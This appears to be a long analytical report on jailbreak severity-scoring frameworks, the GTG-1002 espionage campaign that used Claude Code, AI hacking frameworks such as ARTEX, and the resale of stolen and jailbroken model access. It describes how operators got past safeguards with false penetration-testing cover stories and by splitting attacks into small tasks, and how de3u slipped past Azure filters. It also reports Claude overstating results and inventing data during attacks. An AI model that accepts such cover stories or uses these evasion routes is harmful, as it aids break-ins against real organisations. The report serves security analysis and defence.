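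The rule against lowering a level is sensible, because a company facing bad publicity would be tempted to argue that its case was less serious than the sum indicated. But the rule covers only the last step. All four axis scores are also judgements, so a company that wanted a lower rating could score itself leniently. The capability gain score matters most, because a zero ends the process and apparently leaves no level to raise.

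### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Forum's framework keeps Anthropic's basic design, with somewhat different names and rules. Ferreira reports that the assessor scores each of the four components from 0 to 3, and that the framework groups the components into severity and likelihood.

| What the assessor judges | Anthropic's draft (July 2026) | The Forum's version 1.0 (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
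| What the attacker gains | Capability gain, up to 4 | Capability gain, 0 to 3 |
| How much the technique unlocks | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope, 0 to 3 |
| How much work an attack takes | Ease of weaponisation | Ease of deployment, 0 to 3 |
| How easily others can get the technique | Discoverability | Ease of discovery, 0 to 3 |
| Special role of capability gain | A zero ends the scoring | Sets a floor and a ceiling for the result |

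Capability scope is slightly looser than Anthropic's breadth. Kumari summarizes it as how broad or how powerful the unlocked capability is, whereas Anthropic counts the tasks and targets. The looser version may fit some cases better, such as a technique that unlocks a single but very powerful kind of attack. But capability scope also overlaps with capability gain, so assessors could count the same fact twice.

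The floor and ceiling are a bigger change. A widely known jailbreak might work at the first attempt and on many tasks, but give answers barely better than those from free tools. Under Anthropic's draft, it earns points on the other three axes once its gain is above zero. Under the Forum's framework, the small gain also limits how high the final rating can go. Conversely, a secret and difficult technique might produce an exploit that only a handful of experts could have written. Anthropic's draft relies on the assessor to raise the level. The Forum's floor stops the rating from falling too low, whatever the assessor thinks of the difficulty.

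That leaves less room for discretion, which is an improvement because the assessor may work for the company whose model failed. But it gives even more weight to capability gain, which is probably the hardest of the four components to measure. An assessor can count tasks and time an attack, but measuring capability gain means comparing the model's answers with everything else an attacker could use.

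Ferreira says nobody should rely on the framework yet. The Forum calls version 1.0 an initial release, plans to test it on different jailbreaks and has asked for public comments until 21 December 2026, so the rules may change. It is also too early to tell whether two assessors at different companies would give the same jailbreak the same score.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates its scale with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. It affected Log4j, a free component that very many Java programs use to keep logs. If an attacker got a vulnerable program to log a specially written line of text, the program could fetch code from the attacker's computer and run it. Sometimes typing the line into a website's search box was enough. Log4Shell has the highest possible CVSS score, 10.

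Suppose somebody had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and it had found Log4Shell, at a time when, as Anthropic assumes, no other tool or model could. The assessor starts with capability gain. The model has done an expert's work and the consequences of misuse are severe, so the finding fits Anthropic's description of a 4. Breadth scores 0 if the technique works only for Log4Shell, and more if it also finds other kinds of flaws. Ease of weaponisation and discoverability depend on the technique too, so a single plain prompt shared online would score far higher than a secret method that needs many retries. The assessor then adds up the scores and considers raising the level. Anthropic's first example of a reason to raise it is a new and critical flaw in widely used software, so even a narrow, difficult jailbreak could receive a high final rating.

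If somebody jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw, the capability gain is zero because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell. The scoring stops there, and the finding is CJS-0. The Forum's framework also gives zero to a jailbreak that adds nothing beyond available tools. The CVSS base score is still 10. Both scores can be right, because an unpatched machine is as exposed as it was in 2021, but an attacker no longer needs a jailbroken model to find the flaw.

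Anthropic says that the model's behaviour is the same in each case and that only the baseline has moved. But the same output may come from different abilities. A model that found Log4Shell before anyone had written about it must have worked it out, whereas a present-day model has probably read thousands of pages about it in training and may just recognise it. Its answer is therefore weak evidence about whether the jailbreak would help an attacker find an unknown flaw. To assess that, the technique has to be tried on code unfamiliar to the model.

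### Amazon's finding on Anthropic's scale

The same problem appears with Amazon's "fix this code" finding, which led to the recall of Fable 5. The table applies Anthropic's four axes to the public information about it.

| Axis | Evidence | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | In Anthropic's retests, at least three other models found the same flaws and eight reproduced the exploit | Zero, so the finding is CJS-0 |
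| Breadth | The request worked on a number of known and planted flaws | Above zero |
| Ease of weaponisation | The prompt takes no skill, but the researchers needed several manual steps to turn the output into scripts | Fairly high |
| Discoverability | Amazon kept its paper private, but an outside expert who read it found the technique easy | Full marks or zero, depending on which fact counts |

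If Anthropic's retests are right, only the first row matters. If the gain were above zero, all the other rows except perhaps the last would raise the rating. The rating therefore depends on the result of trying the same request on flaws that weaker models miss, an experiment nobody has published.

The assessor also has to decide whether to score what the researchers obtained or what the technique could obtain. In its Log4Shell examples, Anthropic scores a particular output, and on that basis Amazon's finding gets zero. A CVSS scorer instead assumes a reasonable worst case. Doing the same for jailbreaks would be fairer to the public, because researchers who test with harmless, well-known flaws are acting responsibly, and their caution shouldn't by itself produce a low score. It would also mean more work for the developer, since somebody would have to try the technique on hard problems before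 rating it.

In the last row, two of the draft's scoring rules conflict. Anthropic gives 0 to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential and full marks to an obvious one, but Amazon's technique was both. Full marks seem more sensible, because keeping a three-word request secret does little good when any programmer might type it. If the confidentiality rule took priority, the score would have been 0 on 12 June and would have risen once Anthropic described the technique publicly.

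Having the scale in June might not have prevented the recall. Officials who distrusted Anthropic's account of its own model would also have distrusted its score for capability gain, but they would have had to say which gain they feared.

### A baseline that moves

Both scales compare a jailbroken model with what else is available at the time, so the same behaviour scores lower as other tools improve. Anthropic presents this as a strength. If many available models can find a flaw, an attacker doesn't need Fable 5, and blocking it mostly hurts the people trying to fix the flaw. A fixed baseline would also fill the scale with old findings that no longer help anyone, making the new and dangerous ones harder to spot.

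Many small gains can add up to a large one that the scores for individual jailbreaks don't capture. Suppose that every few months a company releases a model slightly better at hacking than any before it, and someone jailbreaks it. Each jailbreak gets a low score because it offers little beyond the tools of the previous few months. After three years, an ordinary criminal can do what once took a specialist team, even though each low score was accurate.

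If open-weight models keep catching up with the best closed ones within months, a rating could be out of date before the developer has fixed the weakness. A score would mean little without a date and a list of the tools the assessor used for comparison.

It is also unclear which tools belong in the baseline. Five of the eight models that reproduced the exploit in Anthropic's retests were Anthropic's own. Counting them is reasonable because an attacker can use them, but it lets a company lower the severity rating of a jailbreak in its next model by first releasing a capable model with weaker safeguards. A rival's weakly safeguarded model would have the same effect. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found that some leading models are cheap to jailbreak, so the assessor has to decide whether a jailbroken rival is an "available tool". Including it would reflect the attacker's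 real options, but it would also let the least careful company set the standard for everyone else.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question and says companies might benefit from common practices for it. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that today's advanced cyber capabilities may become commonplace. Neither document solves the problem of gains that build up slowly.

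The moving baseline is less of a problem because the two scales are not the only check. Every member of the Forum has published a framework with capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one gets extra scrutiny or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, for instance, depends on what a model can do to well-defended systems, not on how far it is ahead of its rivals, so it doesn't move when competitors catch up. It seems best to use the moving baseline to decide which jailbreak to repair first, and a fixed standard to decide whether to sell a model at all. That works only if nobody treats a CJS-0 rating as evidence that a model is safe to release.

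### Who does the scoring

Companies that sell AI models, or access to them, wrote both scales. Anthropic's drafting partners included its rival Google, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), and the Forum is an association of developers. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale run by the companies whose products it grades will have the same credibility problem as the scoring systems some software vendors run for themselves. The article's writer would prefer a body with wider membership to do the work, ideally OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance and is developing AIVSS, a scoring system for AI flaws in general. The writer is a founding member of AIVSS and admits to bias. Representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the National Security Agency are also founding members, so the move would widen participation but still include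 the developers.

Cooperation between rivals limits bias in the scale to some extent. Amazon sells its own models and reported the Fable 5 finding, so it has little reason to accept a scale that rates every Anthropic failure as trivial. But all the developers have an interest in low scores, because high ones could lead to recalls, delays and bad headlines for any of them. Competition is therefore unlikely to correct a bias towards low scores.

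Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more concerned about individual reports. They say companies dispute the severity of researchers' findings and set the timetable for repairs alone. A public scale helps a little, because a researcher can score a finding before reporting it and argue about a particular axis. Capability gain is still hard to establish, because the researcher would need to run the same test on many other models, and a developer can always reply with private results. Anthropic has asked for criticism of its draft and opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report security flaws. But Anthropic reviews those submissions itself.

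The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) proposed a larger role for government four days before the Fable order ended. It wants the United States to have a central place for receiving reports of new jailbreaks, assessing their severity and deciding on a proportionate response. It also wants the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, and the National Security Agency to meet developers monthly to discuss whether attackers or defenders are ahead.

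The June order is also a reason for caution about this idea, since the government published neither its evidence nor its criteria. Axios reported in July that federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for testing the abilities of leading models. If the government used those test results as its baseline, its scores could be more accurate than a company's, but outsiders could not check them. The most helpful assessor would have access to the models, no stake in the result, and permission to publish the comparison behind each score.

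### Techniques that nobody has reported

The discoverability score depends on a guess about what other people know. If a trusted researcher finds a technique after months of work and tells only the developer, Anthropic's draft scores its discoverability as 0. But a criminal group or an intelligence service may have been using the technique long before. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks, and people who make money from a technique have good reason to keep it secret.

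Intelligence agencies and criminals treat software flaws the same way, and software security has a partial solution. Resilient Cyber describes EPSS, which uses more than 1,400 features and data from several security firms to estimate the probability that someone will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Jailbreaks have no equivalent of EPSS or the CISA list, and none of the four factors in either jailbreak severity scale records whether anyone has already used the technique.

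A developer could often find out whether anyone has used a jailbreak on models that run on its own servers. Once it knows how the jailbreak works, it can search its stored conversations for similar prompts, much as Anthropic searched its transcripts for tests that had escaped their environment. A match from a suspicious account would be far better evidence of danger than an estimate of how hard the technique is to discover. But the search covers only conversations the developer has kept, and an attacker who splits a job across accounts or disguises each prompt may leave no clear pattern. Finding nothing would therefore be somewhat reassuring, but it would not justify a score of 0.

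Anthropic's draft doesn't answer this objection directly. It does let the assessor raise a level when the scores underestimate the real risk, and evidence of use by criminals would surely qualify. But this leaves the assessor to decide whether to count an important fact. A simple improvement would be to give full marks for discoverability whenever the logs show hostile use, and to allow a score of 0 only after the developer has searched them. The Forum could still add such a rule before it finalises its framework.

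### Misuse that neither scale covers

Both scales rate only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover general financial crime, or fraud and scams that involve no malicious software, and the severity scale doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons. Hacking is a practical place to start because an assessor can run an exploit against a test computer to see whether it works, and can give the same task to other models within hours. Nobody can safely test a plan for a biological weapon this way.

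A government test published in November illustrates what this leaves out. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* describes how investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, tried to get attack plans from the consumer versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok available in the spring of 2026. They gave two chatbots a bombing scenario and the other two an attack on the electricity grid. All four refused at first. The investigators then used familiar jailbreak methods, including role play, encoded text and gradual steering, and each chatbot produced a plan in under 12 hours. The office judged the plans viable, withheld its prompts and did not say which model wrote which plan.

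None of these plans would get a score on either scale, because they concerned physical attacks. The boundary looks especially arbitrary in the grid scenario. Anthropic prohibits digital sabotage of power systems, so a jailbreak that helped someone shut down a substation by computer would count, but one that helped them attack it in person would not. The idea of capability gain would still be useful here, because an assessor would want to know how much the plans added to what a determined person could find with a search engine. Calling a plan "viable" doesn't settle that. Homeland Security Newswire likewise argues that how much the weak safeguards matter depends on the other defences behind them.

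A single technique may also work across several fields. 0DIN's formula directly raises the score for this, but Anthropic's breadth axis counts only offensive cyber tasks. A jailbreak that helped with a few simple hacking tasks and also unlocked a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens could receive a low cyber rating. Readers would need to know that the rating covers only part of the danger.

Even within cybersecurity, the scales grade techniques rather than incidents. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that an incident's severity should depend on its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not on the jailbreak method alone. Resilient Cyber notes that the same jailbreak matters far more in a model that controls a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. Organisations that use AI would have to add that context themselves, as they were supposed to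 do with CVSS, but Resilient Cyber expects that most won't.

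## The espionage campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations around the world. The company says the group, which it calls GTG-1002, broke into a handful of its targets and left Claude to do 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. If Anthropic is right, the group jailbroke Claude to steal secrets, unlike Amazon's researchers, who jailbroke Fable 5 to test it. Anthropic named no victims, and most of what the public knows about the campaign comes from the company's own records.

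### How the operators got Claude to help

The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that runs commands and operates other programs for its user, usually to write software. It refuses a plain request to hack somebody. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray (2025) describes asking it for a hacking program and being bluntly refused.

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators got round this partly by falsely claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also built a program, which Anthropic calls the framework, that split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Listing the services on a network or checking whether a password works is a normal part of an authorised test,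 and no copy was given enough information to show that the target had not agreed to one.

In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic calls this jailbreaking. The attackers used the model's help in real break-ins, so it would probably count as a jailbreak even under the strict definition that the company defended in June 2026.

### What the model did and what people decided

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases.

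| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the targets and supplied the cover story |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| 3. Finding flaws | Looked for weaknesses, then wrote and tested exploits | Approved the move to a real break-in |
| 4. Spreading through the network | Collected logins and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the logins and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
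| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| 6. Documentation | Kept records that let the operators resume or hand over the work | Apparently passed access to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that people made four to six critical decisions in each campaign. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. In another, Claude worked on a database for two to six hours, and the operator worked for five to twenty minutes.

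The figure of 80 to 90% is hard to interpret. Anthropic says it is based on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but doesn't explain how it turned these into a percentage. In the two examples, people accounted for roughly 5% of the time spent, well below the 10 to 20% share Anthropic gives them, so the figure probably measures something other than hours.

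Anthropic's full report puts the human share at 10 to 20% of "total effort", but this figure also seems to leave out the preparation. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part. The human share would be surprisingly low if it included that work. Klein estimated that without the framework the attacks would have taken a team of about ten. Even with it, they needed a human operator, which he said was why Anthropic had not called the operation fully automatic.

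Anthropic also corrected its shorter post, which first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. The company had offered this rate as a sign that no human team could keep up. The day after publishing the post, it changed the figure to thousands of requests in all, often several per second. That is still faster than a person can type, but the original rate was hundreds of times higher.

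According to Anthropic, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data throughout the campaign. It claimed to have obtained logins that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, so they saved less time. Anthropic regards these errors as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### How Anthropic investigated

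Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. It says little about how, except that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days it investigated the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it identified them. It also notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and shared what it learned with the authorities. It published its findings about two months after it first noticed the activity.

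Banning the accounts stopped the group from using Claude but could not remove it from networks it had already entered. In one case, Claude created a hidden account in a victim's database so the operators could return. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams. The notices to victims therefore probably mattered more than the bans. Anthropic didn't say how many organisations it notified, when the attacks had begun or how many accounts it closed.

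The company says it then improved the classifiers it uses to spot cyberattacks and began work on a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Its existing classifiers had not stopped the campaign at the start. Splitting a task into separate requests hides it from checks that examine one request at a time, and patterns across accounts can be detected only after some activity has taken place.

### What outsiders could check

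Security firms' reports on break-ins usually include indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers or traces left by their tools. Other organisations can search their own records for these to find out whether the same group attacked them. Murray notes that Anthropic's report included none, so defenders could not tell whether they had been victims.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that Anthropic's report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing products already detect the tools it mentions. In BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), the researcher Daniel Card calls the announcement "marketing guff". BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber defence agency CISA, gave the company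 credit for disclosing the attacks but wanted to see the prompts, code samples and failures. Without them, she wrote, nobody could tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to release them to the general public. This is a reasonable way to warn likely targets without showing the attackers how they were detected. However, it did not help smaller organisations outside this group, and none of the recipients appears to have said publicly what the indicators showed.

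Outsiders could at least judge whether such an attack was possible. CyberScoop reports that researchers at New York University had built a similar framework earlier in 2025 with a publicly available version of ChatGPT and used it to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. Murray thought many tasks in a break-in were similar enough to programming for Claude Code to do them.

The rest depends on Anthropic's logs. These should be reliable on what the operators asked and what Claude answered, including the cover story and the division of the work. They are much less reliable on what happened inside the victims' systems, because part of that record is Claude's own account of its successes, which Anthropic says was often wrong. The company says its investigation "validated" a handful of intrusions, but it did not describe how. The number is reliable if the victims helped confirm it.

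Some of the criticism was weaker. Anthropic's 90% figure is the model's share of the work, not the share of requests that succeeded. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, instead asks why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when other users get flattery, refusals and nonsense. Attackers can also tolerate many failures, since a failed attempt sets them back little and a successful one may give them access to a network.

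Ars Technica also asks how useful the automation was when so few attacks succeeded, and whether traditional methods would have done better. They may have done better against any one target, but the group could attack many targets in parallel with a small staff. For that purpose, the number of successes per hour of human work matters more than the success rate, and Anthropic published neither figure.

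Anthropic stood to gain from the story, which made Claude look powerful and supported the company's case for using AI in defence. But it also admitted that its safeguards had failed, that most of the attacks were unsuccessful and that its model invented results. It would probably have left out the last two if it were only advertising.

### The dispute over China

Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence", but its report gave no evidence for this, as The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) points out. Klein later told CyberScoop that the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and that the targets fitted the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop work during a Chinese holiday.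 Klein said he had more evidence that he could not disclose.

The overlap in infrastructure is potentially the strongest of these points, and another security firm could test it if it had the addresses. The working hours are weaker evidence because, although they fit a salaried team in China, a commercial contractor would keep the same hours and a careful impostor could copy them.

The next day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the details, called such accusations groundless and said that China opposes hacking, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025). He would probably have said this whether or not the claim was true, but he was right that Anthropic had shown the public no evidence.

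Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that Chinese state hackers would more naturally use a private model of their own, because an American company with a large security team was likely to catch them. She suggested that the group wanted publicity, to show Washington what it could do. The group may instead have picked the best coding tool available and expected its cover story to last longer. By September 2026 Anthropic had also caught suspected Russian state hackers using Claude, so state hackers seem willing to risk being caught.

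Anthropic's later work weakens part of its original case. The 2025 report described GTG-1002 as well resourced and professionally coordinated, which suggests a state. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, because AI lets individuals work at that level. One of its examples is a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations, including foreign government agencies. Two of the group's operators were undergraduates. The 2026 publication also calls the 2025 campaign "suspected" state-sponsored. This may just be looser wording, and the overlaps Klein mentioned don't depend on sophistication, but a state connection is best treated as likely rather than established.

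### Developers' reports as evidence

Anthropic's September 2026 publication answered some of the company's critics without saying so. It included indicators of compromise for several groups, which other organisations can now use to search for those groups in their own records. According to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, it also showed snippets of malicious code and prompts.

Anthropic also describes a Russian-speaking operator, which it tracks as GTG-20006, who targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly connected with the war in Ukraine. The operator's AI agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware and rewrote it until it went undetected. The group also compromised firms that run hotel Wi-Fi in order to reach guests' devices. Microsoft had described this hotel method in July 2026, which supports that part of Anthropic's account but doesn't by itself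 confirm how much of the work AI did, since that evidence is in Anthropic's logs.

Even good reports of this kind give a partial view, because a developer sees only the use of its own models and only the misuse it catches. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI to write malicious software and similar tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). That figure leaves out anyone who disguised their requests well enough to avoid detection and anyone who used a model on their own computer. The cases that developers choose to write up are an even more selective sample, and Anthropic says that those in its September publication are not typical.

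Claims that an attack was the first of its kind need particular caution. Anthropic believed that GTG-1002 was the first documented case of a large attack carried out mostly without people. In August 2026 an Israeli firm claimed the first end-to-end autonomous attack, against Taiwan's government, according to Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI*. In November Google announced the first fully automated attack and attributed it to Russian-speaking hackers, according to Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026). All three claims could be right, because "mostly", "end-to-end" and "fully" set different standards, and there is no agreed limit on how much a person may do before an attack stops being autonomous.

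### Intrusions that others confirmed in 2026

In October 2026 hackers broke into the Cloud Backup service of ConnectWise, a company that provides IT services to other businesses. Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. It said the group had used ARTEX, a free program in which AI agents plan and carry out a break-in once a person sets the goal.

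ConnectWise, the victim, confirmed much of this. Singh (2026), in *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally*, quotes ConnectWise's chief executive, Manny Rivelo, as saying that a China state-aligned group was responsible. The company shut the service down and restored it in stages. Rivelo warned that the hackers might still have access to individual customers' systems. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* reports that ConnectWise based its conclusion partly on information from Microsoft. The evidence for the use of AI comes from Microsoft. China's embassy in Washington denied the accusation.

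Microsoft could see the attack from the targets' side because the group was trying to log in to accounts on Microsoft's cloud. In one five-day run, the hackers tried passwords on 327 accounts at eight organisations and failed more than 151,000 times. Most of their targeting failed, but in several cases they gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems within three hours of first targeting it. Microsoft cautioned that a successful login does not prove that anyone took data.

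An earlier case had no reported state involvement. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking hacker used commercial AI tools to get into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries. These devices guard the edge of a network. Aviatrix, a security vendor, gives these figures from Amazon's investigation and says the hacker exploited weak passwords and exposed management pages. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, found that the hacker then relied on well-known open-source tools. Arete, a firm that helps companies after break-ins, concluded that AI had made the hacker more efficient but had not replaced technical skill.

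Both cases make the central claim in Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 easier to believe, though neither proves the account. Companies that did not supply the AI model have now watched AI-assisted hackers get into real networks, with the same mixture of high speed and frequent failure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports that the European Commission also confirmed that an AI-driven attack had taken some of its systems offline. A report that China-linked hackers used ARTEX against the CIA and FBI is less certain. It comes from US officials who spoke to the New York Times, and the FBI declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*.

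ARTEX also removes the need to build a framework. In 2025 GTG-1002 needed skilled people for this, and Klein called it the hardest part of the operation. In July 2026 a GitHub user published ARTEX for anyone to download. The developer withdrew it in October because of misuse, but copies remained, and by late November the security company Infrawatch had counted more than 130 variants.

### How much the jailbreak added

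Anthropic says GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source security-testing tools, and that the group's own programming went into connecting them to Claude. Skilled hackers had used such tools by hand for years. If the group did work for a state, it could presumably have found the ten people Klein thought the job would otherwise need. Existing tools would therefore probably have been enough to break into any one victim. The jailbreak let a few operators attack about 30 organisations at high speed, and some of the handful that were breached might have escaped if the group had been limited to fewer targets.

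Anthropic now measures uplift by speed, scale and depth. Its published evidence on GTG-1002 supports a gain in speed and scale. The evidence includes no exploit that a competent human could not have written, and no victim that the group could reach only with AI. The gains still matter for the jailbreak's severity, because Anthropic's 2026 severity scale counts greatly speeding up an expert's work as well as providing answers an expert could not produce.

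The group might also have used a different model if Claude had refused. By October 2026 that was clearly an option. The security company CrowdStrike found another China-linked group, which it calls VAPOR PANDA, running the AI hacking framework ARTEX mainly on the Chinese model DeepSeek. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, the hackers targeted more than 200 organisations in under two weeks, and CrowdStrike confirmed that they had been active inside nine. A human operator directed the attacks in Mandarin. ARTEX can run on almost any model and is presented as a tool for authorised security tests, which is much the same cover story that GTG-1002's operators had to invent.

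This does not show that the group had an equally good alternative in September 2025. ARTEX did not exist then, and the free models were weaker. For Fable 5, Anthropic gave the same flaws to other models and published which ones succeeded. No one has published a similar test for GTG-1002, though Anthropic has the prompts and could run the tasks on the open-weight models available that September. It could also run ordinary scanning tools and compare the results, which would answer Easterly's question.

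If Claude had refused, the group might have moved to a model that nobody was monitoring. Because the group used Claude, Anthropic could watch the attack, close the accounts and warn the victims. If a group runs an open-weight model on its own computers, only its targets, their suppliers or security firms can catch it. For now they have a fair chance, because AI attack tools produce a lot of detectable activity. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the tools "trade stealth for speed", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), but warns that later ones may be harder to detect.

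Jailbreaking a model like Claude probably helps people more when they don't have ten skilled colleagues. In the spring of 2026, according to Anthropic, a single French-speaking activist used Claude, through access stolen from customers, to attack European political parties and their suppliers. The activist took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions. Someone working alone could have used the same free tools without AI, but would have needed far more time and knowledge to attack so many organisations. Anthropic does not say whether the activist had to jailbreak Claude. If Claude treated the requests as ordinary programming, better resistance to jailbreaks would not have prevented the theft.

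## The sale of jailbroken and stolen access

The activist who attacked European political parties in 2026 reached Claude through access stolen from its customers. Other people sell such access as a business. Buyers get to use a well-known company's model through someone else's account, usually with a way round its safeguards, so they don't need to know how to hack or spend time finding a jailbreak. The outsiders who reached Mythos Preview through a contractor are not known to have sold anything. Two sellers are unusually well documented: Storm-2139, a network that Microsoft sued in December 2024, and Kriminal.ai, a chatbot service that researchers analysed in August 2026.

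### Storm-2139 and the stolen Microsoft keys

Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. A customer's software identifies itself with an API key, a string of 52 random characters, and anyone who has the key can pose as the customer. In late July 2024, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company found somebody using stolen keys to make content it prohibits. It does not know how the thieves got all of the keys. Members of the network collected login details that customers had exposed publicly, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). Programmers sometimes publish code with a key in it, and thieves run software that searches for such keys.

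Microsoft divides the network into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made the images. Providers often offered several levels of service and payment, and buyers got detailed instructions for producing illicit content. Microsoft's public account does not include prices.

The main tool, de3u, was a simple page where users described the picture they wanted. It turned the description into a request that looked as if it came from a real Azure customer and sent it through a proxy, a server that forwards other people's traffic. The request reached Azure with a stolen key attached. OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, made the picture, and the proxy saved a copy and sent the picture to the user.

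The keys only got users past the login. Azure also checks requests and results for harmful content and rewrites risky descriptions, including those of public figures, before they reach DALL-E. Microsoft alleges that de3u tried to prevent this rewriting and told users when Azure had rejected a description, which helped the group work out how to get past the filters. The network therefore sold unauthorised access and a jailbreak together. Azure's monitoring was also poorly suited to stolen keys, because when Microsoft confirms abuse it normally emails the customer, who here was a victim of the theft.

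Microsoft says the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. It kept the celebrities' names and the images out of its filings. Azure attaches data to each picture that identifies it as AI-generated, but the group's system could replace this data with its own. That would make it harder for people to prove that sexual images of them were fake. Three of the seven users described in the complaint apparently made nothing that Microsoft forbids, so they may just have wanted a cheap image generator.

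### How Microsoft traced the members

Microsoft first sued people it could not name, and the federal court in Virginia let it seize a website the network depended on. When the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, members began guessing at one another's identities in channels that Microsoft was monitoring. One wrote that a developer known as Fiz had left a real name on two code-hosting sites, and someone posted a link to a matching LinkedIn profile. Suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, and others published the lawyers' personal details. The sender of one email claimed that a proxy had more than 3,500 users.

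In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified one person in Illinois and another in Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases. It dropped its claims against the Illinois resident but kept the right to bring them again. It also said it was preparing to refer the matter to prosecutors in the United States and abroad.

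This is Microsoft's side of a lawsuit. Tips from people trying to shift the blame are poor evidence on their own, but Microsoft also had its own service records, the seized website and the legal power to demand records from others. The evidence that somebody stole keys and made the images is probably stronger than the evidence about who did what.

It is unclear how the case ended. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), a page that tracks the lawsuit, lists no news coverage after the seizure order. Closing one website left other parts of the trade in place. Microsoft describes several versions of the proxy software, including one for Google's cloud that used what appeared to be stolen Google keys.

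### Kriminal.ai and its link to Grok

Kriminal.ai is an ordinary website that appears in Google search results. It promises to answer anything without filters and takes cryptocurrency through a payment service that does not check customers' identities. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) lists a limited free plan and the following paid plans.

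| Plan | Price per month | Messages (claimed) | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $12.99 | About 200 | Basic chat |
| Operative | $34.99 | About 600 | Role play, live web search and a mode for writing code |
| Shadow Dev | $59.99 | About 1,200 | All features, including image generation |
| Ghost | $99 | About 1,800 | Four personas, for tracing money, writing exploits, analysing documents and inventing identities |

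Buyers can also pay 10 cents a message. A dossier on somebody, compiled from public sources, costs 55 to 90 cents.

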